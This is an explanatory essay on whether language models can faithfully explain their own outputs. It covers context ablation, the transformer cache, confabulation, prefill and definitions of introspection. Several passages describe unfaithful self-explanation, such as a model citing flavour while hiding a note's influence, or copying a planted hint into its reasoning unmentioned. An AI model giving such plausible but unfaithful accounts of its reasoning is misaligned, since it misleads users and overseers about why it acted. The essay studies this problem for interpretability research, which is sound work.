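# Whether language models can account for the text that produced their outputs

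## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users often ask an assistant why it gave a certain answer, and they nearly always get a fluent reply. But the model produces that reply by the same prediction process as the original answer, and researchers disagree about how informative it is. The reply could come from reasoning about the real causes of the earlier text, or it could be a story that merely fits that text.

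### How the text comes about

The unit of text is the token: a word, or a fragment of one. A model computes each new token from its context, meaning all the tokens it has to work from at that moment. These include the operator's instructions at the top (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model itself has written so far. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the words "So long and thanks for" as their example. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling step then draws one token at random, in proportion to these numbers. Say it draws "all". That word joins the context, the network computes fresh probabilities from the longer text, and "the" now leads with 0.77. In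 symbols, each token is a draw

$$t_i \sim p(\cdot \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

and the formula treats tokens that a person typed and tokens that the model produced alike. (Markers in the text do show whose turn it is.)

A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a token. So any information a later explanation uses about an earlier answer must come from the visible text or from stored results of the earlier computation, which systems commonly keep in a cache. The random draw happens outside the network. There may be a good account of why "all" and "the" were both likely, but only chance explains why one came out rather than the other.

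Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is the chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the case of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm: the model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13, adds up the sides and ends with 30 cm. Because these steps enter the context before the answer does, they can influence it. A self-explanation, text in which a model says why it produced an output, usually comes afterwards, when it is too late to have influenced anything. (Usage varies. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, count chain of thought as a self-explanation too.)

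Someone other than the model can also write part of its turn, a technique called prefill. According to the developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, if the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the response continues directly from it. Some models reject such requests with an error. Where prefill works, an experimenter can insert an answer the model never produced into its turn, then ask the model for the reasons behind that answer.

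### Tea or coffee

Suppose a café uses a language model as an assistant on its website. The staff write near the top of the model's context that the café has surplus coffee this week. A customer asks, "Tea or coffee?" and the model answers, "Coffee." When the customer asks why, the model replies that coffee has the richer flavour.

Flavour is a good reason to choose coffee, but it may have had nothing to do with this answer. When the model writes its explanation, the context holds the note, the question, the word "Coffee" and the request for a reason, and the model continues that text as it would any other. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that an explanation is one more output, computed from a context that includes the original answer, and that it justifies the answer at the level of content without tracing the activations. The paper adds that people are in the same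 position, since nobody who explains a remark reports on their neurons. Even so, a content-level justification can make sense and still leave out the note.

The way to check is to delete the note, keep everything else, and run the question again. One rerun is not enough. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "coffee" has probability 0.9 with the note and 0.4 without it. Then four reruns in ten still produce coffee with the note gone, and somebody who tried only once might conclude that the note had been idle. The thing to compare is the probability, which an experimenter can read off directly or estimate from many reruns. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure the effect of removing a passage as the drop in the log-probability of the original response. For the café that is

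$$\log p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{note, question}) - \log p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{question}) = \log \frac{0.9}{0.4} \approx 0.81.$$

A drop of zero would mean removing the note made no difference. Here the note multiplied the chance of coffee by 2.25, so an explanation based only on flavour leaves out something that mattered.

Flavour may still have played a part. "Coffee" still had a probability of 0.4 without the note, perhaps because the model was trained on a great deal of text praising coffee. Editing the context can't remove the effects of training, but it can counteract them, for example by adding a line that says today's coffee is stale and bitter. If the probability of "coffee" then hardly falls, flavour seems an unlikely explanation for the original answer. If it does fall, the model is at least sensitive to flavour, but that doesn't show that flavour influenced the original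 answer.

Real contexts hold many sentences, and testing them one at a time takes a lot of computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove random subsets and fit a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. In one of their examples, 32 such removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two of the sentences were responsible for most of the effect. They also distinguish passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. For example, a line on the café's menu about a prize for the flavour of its coffee would support the model's explanation, but deleting it might not change the answer.

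Deletion also has weaknesses. If the surplus appears in two places, removing either mention may not change the answer, even though the two together settled it. The network itself can also have more than one route to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that can find √144 by recalling a memorised fact, running a procedure or matching similar problems. Removing the written step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought does not change its answer, because another route can take over when one fails. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of this sort do not suit self-explanations at all, because outputs vary from run to run, a missing comma can alter them, and a model may still name the sentiment of a review after an experimenter has removed every word that carried sentiment. The first two objections call for more careful experiments, with many reruns and a control that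 removes an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one giving the opening hours. In the third case, an explanation that credited the removed words was probably wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, unless the model could reach the same answer another way, as in the √144 example.

### Three things to account for

An account of the answer "coffee" can describe the words in the context, which of those words changed the output, or the computation that linked the words to the output. A model that does well on one may do badly on the others.

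A model can report the words in its context by reading them. If the customer asks whether the instructions mention coffee, the model can copy out the note. It could also list every other sentence, including the allergens and the opening hours, but even a flawless list might not show which sentence raised the probability of "coffee" from 0.4 to 0.9. That depends on what would have happened with a different context, which this context doesn't state. The model may still guess that the coffee surplus was responsible, but any outsider who read the same text would guess the same, so a correct guess isn't evidence of special knowledge.

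A model that correctly names the note as the cause could still be wrong about how the note had its effect. Perhaps the word "coffee", having occurred once, simply became more likely to occur again. Or perhaps the network computed something closer to a sales consideration, in which it recommends coffee because the café wants to get rid of its stock. Deleting the note produces the same drop of 0.81 in either case. Rewriting the note to say that the café has run out of coffee would help to tell them apart, since this keeps the word but reverses the commercial logic. Edits like this reduce the number of possible explanations but do not show the steps inside the network.

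### Plausible and faithful

The usual terms for judging such explanations come from work on explaining neural networks that predates chat assistants. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The flavour explanation is plausible but, given the drop of 0.81, at best partly faithful.

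Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would misstate what the model had relied on.

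Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must make a difference to the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion must depend on them rather than on a hidden factor (causal dependence). In their triangle example, somebody adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may then copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, so the derivation above it is no longer the reason for the answer. The account must also include all the critical causes, though it need not list every internal operation (completeness). The last condition, soundness, requires correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet concede that soundness is not strict, since a model can itself reason badly. An accurate report of a bad reason is surely faithful, so the term is more useful without the soundness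 condition.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would pass every test, and urged researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, compared kinds of self-explanation on judging the sentiment of a text and found that their faithfulness varied by model. Counterfactual explanations (an edited text that should reverse the model's answer) were more faithful for Llama2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions, which blank out the important words, for Falcon 40B.

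Self-criticism does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to pick out a teenager's answer, told them which answer was the teenager's, and collected their explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using the word stem "stereotyp-" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and it was also the model most influenced by the bias it named. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of the process that produced the guess. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model that relied on a stereotype and says so may be correct. The result does show that a frank and articulate diagnosis is not a sign of good judgement, and after the reveal anyone could have made the diagnosis by comparing the guess with the truth.

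Many published papers depend on the distinction. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought with the help of a language model, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the real computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### The human comparison

People also give false reasons for their own behaviour. Neurologists call it confabulation when patients with certain brain lesions confidently give false explanations of what they did and sincerely believe them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply the term to language models. Like Barez and colleagues, it cites a classic work of social psychology to show that healthy people do something similar.

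That classic, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, including "ocean-moon". Later, in what looked like a separate task, they had to name a detergent. Learning the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. When asked straight afterwards why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. As in the café example, they knew what had been in the context but did not identify what had changed the output.

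Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this position judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting any memory of the process. On this account, they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Volunteers read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how various details had affected their ratings, while outsiders who never saw the file guessed at the effects from a one-line description. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable she was, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

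They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that a cue which doubles a response may still affect it less than the cause the student named. Their studies did not show that people could never be accurate, and Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. In another of the experiments, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the right-most pair but never mentioned its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that this tests knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection is observation of the deciding itself, and that a person might observe the deciding well without knowing what caused it.

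The comparison with language models is loose in at least one way that helps the experimenter. About half of the students who said "Tide" after learning "ocean-moon" would presumably have said it anyway, but nobody can find out which half, because no student can unlearn the pair and answer again. With a model, the experimenter can restore the exact context, remove the note about the coffee, and read the new probability of that answer.

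## What a transformer can still read of its earlier steps

When the customer asks why the assistant answered "Coffee", the computation that produced the answer has likely left intermediate results behind. The model can use some of these, as well as the visible text, as it writes its explanation. The design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, determines which ones it can use.

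### Layers, attention and the cache

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, has 64 layers. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* describes two kinds of block in the stack. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and MLP blocks (small neural networks) process information within a single position. Each block adds its result to the vector, so the vector at each position is a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and a standard reference is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

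Let $x_i^{(l)}$ be the running total at position $i$ after layer $l$. Layer $l$ begins by multiplying the total from the layer below by three matrices, which training has fixed, to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q\, x_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad k_i = W_K\, x_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_i = W_V\, x_i^{(l-1)}.$$

A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a file, and a value like the contents of the file. The network compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes position $i$ the weighted average of the values:

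$$\text{attention}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose that, at the position just before the café's answer, the earlier tokens "surplus", "tea" and "hours" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the rest of the text. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value of "surplus" gets two thirds of the total weight. A real layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices.

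The keys and values in layer $l$ come from the running totals after layer $l-1$. So layer $l$ at a later token can draw on what the first $l-1$ layers computed at every earlier token, including the tokens of the model's own answer. Systems usually store the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

The blogger nostalgebraist explains a limit on what later tokens can read, for non-specialists, in *information flow in transformers*. Each layer can read previous positions only at its own depth in the network, so it cannot use results that later layers produced there. Suppose some result first appears after layer 60 of 64, at the position just before "Coffee". No later token can read it below its own layer 61, which leaves three more layers to turn it into words. Later tokens therefore have the fewest layers left in which to use the most highly processed results.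 The restriction exists because it lets developers train on all the positions of a text at once, layer by layer, which would not work if the first layer at one word had to wait for the last layer at the word before.

The last layer's result never becomes a key or a value. The output projection converts it into probabilities, from which the sampler draws a token. Only that token enters the first layer at the next step, so the model's final probabilities, say 0.9 for "coffee" and 0.1 for "tea", do not pass on to later tokens. Provisional probabilities might, because researchers can recover them by applying the output projection to an intermediate layer (the logit lens). But Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that the last few layers can still change these probabilities considerably.

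The queries and the attention weights also go to waste after each step, since the cache holds neither. A later token can read the blend that attention produced, because the blend has become part of the running total in the layers above. It has no itemised record of the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 that went into it. This is awkward for self-explanation, because the share that came from the note about surplus coffee is close to what the customer wants to know. (Even the weights would not settle the matter, since a token can have a large weight and a value that makes little difference to the answer.)

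A model can get past the depth limit by writing a result down. In a 64-layer model, any path through the cache passes through at most 64 layers, but a result the model writes out is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer at every later token can use it. This is one reason chain of thought helps with hard problems, and also why removing it, as discussed below, can matter so much.

### Sampled or inserted

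No term in these formulas depends on where a token came from. The vector at the bottom of the stack depends only on the token and its position, and each layer depends only on the layer below, at this position and earlier ones. Every entry in the cache therefore depends only on the model's weights and the tokens so far. The cache is the same whether the model sampled "coffee" or an experimenter typed it into the model's turn as prefill.

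Writing a text and reading it should leave the same traces in a model. The model writes one token at a time but can read a whole passage in parallel, and according to nostalgebraist, these are two ways of running the same computation. A provider can discard the cache between turns and recompute it from the text, which, as vgel, Vaněk and colleagues note in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, makes no difference to the model when it generates the next token. Hardware may round slightly differently in the two modes, but ordinary training doesn't teach a model to infer authorship from rounding errors.

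The equivalence holds when the tokens are identical, including the markers that show whose turn it is. A typed word can occasionally break into different tokens from the ones the model would have produced, which could suggest that the model didn't write it. The equivalence also assumes that nobody has altered the activations directly, as some experiments do.

Suppose two conversations are identical token for token, but the model sampled "tea" in one and somebody inserted it in the other. If the model is asked whether the answer was its own, the probability of "yes" must be the same in both, so whatever that probability is, the model will be right half the time on average across the pair. It can do better than chance over many conversations only if the inserted words tend to differ from those the model would have chosen. It would then be inferring authorship from how well the words fit the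 preceding text.

How strong can the inference be? Suppose that the model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.9 and "tea" 0.1, that half of all answers are insertions, and that an inserter picks either word half the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{inserted} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.83,$$

and the same sum for "coffee" gives 0.36. The best policy is to disown "tea" and accept "coffee", and it is right 70% of the time. No model could beat that on a single word under these assumptions, even with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities and of the inserter's habits.

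Longer passages give more to go on, because the likelihood ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{inserted} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n)}{P(\text{sampled} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_n)} = \frac{P(\text{inserted})}{P(\text{sampled})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}{p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})},$$

where $q$ is the inserter's probability for each token and $p$ the model's. "Tea" contributes a factor of 5 and "coffee" a factor of about 0.56. Three choices in a row as unlikely as "tea" bring the probability of insertion to 0.99, and three as likely as "coffee" bring it down to 0.15. One unlikely choice and two likely ones give 0.61, which is hardly worth acting on.

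The assumptions matter as much as the word itself. For example, temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. In the single-word case, a temperature of 2 changes the 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25.

| Change to the example | Probability of insertion after "tea" | After "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Only 1 answer in 100 is an insertion | 0.05 | 0.01 |
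| The inserter copies the model's own probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Insertions are presumably rare in ordinary conversations, so even an odd answer there is probably the model's own. If inserted text imitated the model's writing perfectly, no amount of it would help the model tell the two apart.

Researchers often measure misfit as surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. The surprise is 2.30 for "tea" and 0.11 for "coffee". High surprise alone is a poor sign that a token was inserted. A character in a story might have any of a hundred equally likely names, and each name would have a surprise of 4.6, twice that of "tea", without being suspicious. It helps to compare a token's surprise with the entropy, which is the average surprise expected at that point in the text. The entropy is also 4.6 for the names but only 0.33 for the choice of drink.

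A model could detect that "tea" doesn't fit while reading the word. The late layers at that position can draw on late results from the position before, where the network was nearly certain to predict "coffee", and compare the two. The model could also reread the question and the note and work out what it would probably say, as an outsider might. Some models sometimes disown inserted answers, so they evidently use something of this kind. But the comparison inside the network would run the same way if the model were reading a transcript in which somebody else had said "tea", so it is evidence about what this model would have said at that point, and only indirectly about who wrote the word.

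The same equivalence is more favorable for explanations. If the customer asks "why?" right after the original exchange, the cache contains what the original computation left there, whether the provider kept the cache or recomputed it, as long as the text has not changed.

### What is missing when the question arrives

The text a transformer rereads often differs from the text that produced its answer, because some services delete a model's reasoning after its turn. Others keep it, and practice varies even between models from the same provider. Suppose an assistant wrote the hidden chain of thought "There is surplus coffee, so I should recommend coffee", and this raised the probability of "coffee" from 0.9 to 0.99. If the service removes the reasoning before the next turn, the network computes new activations for the word "Coffee" from the shorter text. These resemble the activations behind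 the original answer but are not the same, because they come from a context in which "coffee" had a probability of 0.9 and no reason for it had been written out. The network also can no longer read the line that most directly influenced the answer.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation a service may cut off the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the staff's note is lost, the model has neither the note nor any activations that followed from it, and flavour may be the best explanation that the remaining text allows. A summary that says "the café wants to sell coffee" keeps the gist, but the model then has only a description of what caused its earlier output. A service may also hand the second turn to a different model, which will build a cache from the same words with its own weights.

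Even a complete text omits the random number that selected each token and, usually, the sampling temperature. Suppose the assistant answered "tea", which had a probability of 0.1, and the customer asks why it did not say "coffee", which the note favoured. An accurate answer would be that the model gave coffee a much higher probability, but tea was selected by chance. A model that offers a substantive reason for preferring tea is explaining a preference that the network may not have had.

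Anyone checking a model's explanation of its own output needs the exact tokens the model received on each turn, because the conversation on the screen may leave out reasoning that was in the model's context or show messages that the service has since dropped from it.

### Whether "only more prediction" rules out explanation

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that models have no access to the information they would need to explain their outputs. A true explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved in producing the output, and a model's explanation cannot reflect this information if the model cannot draw on it when writing. Sarkar describes generating the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". He adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't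 solve the problem, because the two may influence each other but the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism. He proposes calling such statements "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output they claim to explain, and wants chat assistants to label them that way.

The point about another execution is correct, but it proves little. The café's assistant also runs another execution when it copies the opening hours from its instructions, and it gets them right because that execution read them. An accurate account depends on which information the new execution can reach, and this differs across the items on Sarkar's list. The model has no record of its training data beyond what its weights have absorbed. It computes with its parameters, but they don't appear in any key or value. It can read earlier activations in projected form, because layer $l$ at the later token reads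 a projection of what layer $l-1$ held at the earlier one.

Sarkar stated the lack of access only as a condition, with an "if". Herrewijnen and colleagues, who rely on his argument in their 2026 position paper, state it as a fact about language models, though they conclude only that genuine introspection is "unlikely". They also warn that asking for an explanation can affect the decision itself. That is a good reason to ask afterwards if the aim is to study an undisturbed answer, but it has no bearing on how much of the earlier computation a later explanation can draw on.

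The best-known statement of the opposite view is a 2025 post on X, *How information flows through transformers*, by Janus, a member of the nonprofit research institute that *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) introduces. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise the argument in a document they used in their experiments. Information can move up through the layers at one position, and across positions through the keys and values, and it can take these steps in any order. To get $m$ positions to the right and $n$ layers up, it therefore has

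$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

routes to choose from. For two positions and one layer that makes three routes. For 20 positions and 30 layers it makes about 47 trillion. Janus concludes that anyone who says language models cannot in principle introspect on their past states is wrong about the architecture.

This succeeds as a reply to Sarkar's premise about activations, though one working connection would have been enough. The enormous number of routes adds less than it seems to, because they all pass through the same vectors of limited length and so cannot each carry a separate message. None of them avoids the depth limit either. A route also helps with explanation only if training has produced weights that send something informative along it and other weights that turn that information into an accurate sentence. The argument shows that the architecture allows access to past computation, but it gives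 no reason to expect a model to use this access when a customer asks about coffee.

Some evidence suggests that the access is more than theoretical. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered the cached states of an earlier turn without changing its text, and under some prompts the Qwen model's answers about that turn shifted. If those answers could depend only on the visible text, they would not have changed. But the alteration was artificial and strong, and detecting it falls far short of tracing an ordinary answer to its causes.

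Sarkar's claim that E cannot reflect the mechanism "accurately or otherwise" is also too strong. A model with no access to its past activations could still read the note, infer that it had probably changed the answer, and be right. He could fairly reply that a correct inference is not a grounded report, but that claim is narrower than the one in his paper's title, and it leaves open how often the inference is good enough to rely on.

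### What training rewards

If the routes exist, the remaining doubt is whether training has taught models to use them. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

over a huge collection of existing text, most of it by people. This sum rewards the model for giving a high probability to whatever word came next. When the text is somebody's account of why they chose coffee, the reward is for predicting what that person would say, and at no point does the procedure compare the sentence with the model's own activations. A model trained this way could give an excellent imitation of a person introspecting without introspecting.

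The post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that when training includes a question about a model's inner workings, the correct answer is nearly always the one in the training text rather than anything the model might observe about itself. So even a model with some ability to introspect might learn not to use it when asked. For example, models tend to miscount the tokens in a sentence, even though tokens are the units they process and, the post suggests, the number is probably somewhere inside the model.

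One commenter reasonably disputed this, because it is not obvious what in training would make a model keep an exact count. Even a limit on answer length would require only a rough one. The commenter added that people do not notice their blind spot, although it is a basic fact about their sight, and suggested looking inside the network for features that track token counts. The attention formula is another reason for doubt, because its weights add up to 1. Averaging five identical values therefore gives the same result as averaging two, so counting takes some extra mechanism. A model that fails to count tokens may just have no count to report.

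In later stages of training, developers often use human ratings of a model's replies, and a rater sees the reply but not the activations. If the assistant says it chose coffee for the flavour, the rater has no way of knowing about the 0.9 and the 0.4, and may well prefer that explanation to a blunt remark about surplus stock. Such ratings favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

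Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, however, rewards whatever leads to success, which might include some self-monitoring. The post gives the example of a model that cannot answer a question. If the model can detect this and say so in its chain of thought, it is less likely to make something up, and a general ability to detect ignorance could be more efficient than memorising which questions are too hard. This seems to be the best reply to the argument from imitation, but it applies mainly to abilities that help a model get tasks right, such as detecting that it lacks an answer. Tracing the word "coffee" to a particular sentence in the instructions mostly doesn't help with that. The post similarly says that shallow abilities that training reinforces directly may not extend to related questions.

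In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models could detect concepts that experimenters had added to their activations. They found that the ability emerged in post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, could bring out the ability, but standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, did not. This fits the idea that copying text teaches little introspection, and it shows that training involves more than imitation. It does not show that preference training rewards accurate accounts of ordinary answers, because giving such accounts is a different task from detecting added concepts.

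Training may also teach models to deny abilities they have. By default, the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied answered "no" when asked about a change to its earlier states, even when its intermediate layers carried signs of the change. They suggest that human raters may have penalised claims to unusual powers, that the training text may make such claims improbable for an AI assistant, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no". They did not test these explanations directly. If any of them is right, a model's statement that it cannot look into its own workings is also open to doubt.

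## What would count as reasoning about one's own output

When a model outputs the word "Coffee" on a customer's screen and a sentence explaining it, any reasoning must be done by whatever produces the text, not by the text itself. That could be the computation behind a single token, the model working over many tokens, or the character that the text portrays. Which of these we choose affects what it means for a model to explain its *own* output.

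### Who does the reasoning

A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, which produces the probabilities for one token. The essay *Winter Garden* identifies "the model" with the forward pass and treats the loop that strings the passes together as ordinary program code. If that is right, no model in the café example explains its own output, because the pass that led to "Coffee" ended before the customer asked why, and each token of the explanation comes from a new pass. A single pass might still report on itself, but only within one token.

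When a model works out the perimeter of a triangle in writing, the derivation takes many passes, so it is more natural to credit the reasoning to the model over many tokens than to any single pass. The model in this sense is the same weights applied repeatedly to a growing text. The philosopher Chalmers similarly argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If we define the reasoner as the model over many tokens, an output is a model's own if its weights produced it, and a later explanation can draw on whatever the text and the cache preserve.

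Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue it as if it were its own, so a report about an earlier turn may combine the work of several entities. They therefore ask for a text and the report on it in a single response, which they treat as the operation of one entity. This makes it more likely that one model produces both, but it also puts the request for a report before the text, where it can influence what the model writes.

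The remaining candidate is the character, the helpful assistant who says "I recommended coffee". In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that such characters can have beliefs and intentions, though they claim only that it is plausible. They use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has mental states if we can predict its behaviour more efficiently by attributing them to it than by using a lower-level description. The characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons fail this test because the players' minds already explain everything the characters do.

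If the character is the reasoner, the reason for its answer is whichever belief or desire best predicts its behaviour. If the assistant recommends coffee to get rid of surplus stock, it should do so less often once the note is deleted, whereas a love of rich flavour would give no reason to expect that change. So even a character can be wrong about why it gave an answer, and deleting the note also tests its explanation.

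Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, accepts none of these candidates. She rejects what she calls the lightweight account of introspection, on which a system introspects if it represents its own states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She argues that such accounts leave out the subject. Introspection is a source of self-knowledge, so the same subject must have both the state and the judgement about it. A model that plays an introspecting character doesn't meet this condition, just as a fictional diary doesn't show that its fictional writer had thoughts. The diary has a real author, but she finds nothing behind the assistant that persists through a conversation. Here she relies on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and that only a textual record connects them.

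The textual record is a stronger connection than Birch's comparison to a doctor's notes for a successor suggests. Keeling and Street reply that if the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, with identical memories, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous, and that two running copies of one model are in that position. The transformer's design supports their reply, because a data centre in Virginia can rebuild from the text the cache that one in Vancouver computed, whereas no doctor could rebuild a colleague's thoughts from notes. Keeling and Street concede that their reply does not cover conversations in which a service switches between different models.

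Zakharova has a further argument for any reader who thinks a subject could exist for just one forward pass. People who feel hungry can be wrong about the hunger, but they cannot sensibly wonder, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker put it, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The question does arise for models, because they judge themselves from text that could have come from anyone. For example, if a prankster had typed "Coffee" into the café assistant's turn, the assistant would be just as likely to write that it had recommended coffee because of the note.

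But explaining a text doesn't require this kind of immunity to error, since a historian can explain a letter somebody else wrote. Zakharova's arguments cast doubt on the "I" in "I said coffee because of the note", and on any claim to self-knowledge. The assistant can still be right or wrong about whether the note caused the answer, even if it isn't a subject.

### Rival definitions of introspection

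Researchers who test models for introspection need a condition that an experiment can check, and the conditions they have proposed conflict. Comșa and Shanahan's is among the easiest to meet. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process, even an indirect one, links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition matches accounts of human introspection that say people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's.

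The condition still excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Parts of the list might loosely correspond to something real. For example, the rhymes in the first couplet probably influenced the later ones. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report, because imitation of what human writers say about their work explains it much better than a link to the model's own states.

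Zakharova objects that functional definitions of introspection are too broad. A smart heating system monitors every room, adjusts the heat and sends its readings to the owner's phone, yet it doesn't introspect. Song, Lederman and colleagues make a similar point in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but they have only read an instrument that anyone in the room could read.

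Song and colleagues require privileged access. They define introspection as any process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could run using the same amount of computation or less. It need not be perfectly reliable. They reason that introspective models would be useful for learning things without an external evaluator, and that a model offers no such benefit if the evaluator could do the same thing with no more computation.

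The comparison depends on what the third party can see and what tools it has. The café's customer cannot see the staff's note, so if the customer were the third party, the assistant would pass just by reading its instructions. A fair comparison gives the third party the whole context. A model that reliably reports a state that takes a lot of computation to probe would qualify today, but the same report might stop qualifying once somebody invents a more efficient probe, even if the model stays the same. That would be strange in a theory of the mind, but it is tolerable for Song and colleagues' purpose, which they say is to capture what matters in practice.

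*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access by comparing a model with an observer who knows only the input and output texts. A model has this access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but the observer cannot. The definition does not compare the resources each would need.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness, which concern how a model's internal state leads to its report more than how reliable the report is. Two of them are accuracy and grounding. A description is accurate if it describes the state correctly, and grounded if it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer only because it was trained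 to, its description is accurate but not grounded.

Internality requires that the causal influence stay inside the network and not pass through the model's sampled outputs. A model that notices its recent replies are strange might correctly conclude that somebody has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its restrictions), but this would not meet the requirement because the model has only read its own transcript. For the same reason, Lindsey finds Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection too weak, since it counts access to any facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone.

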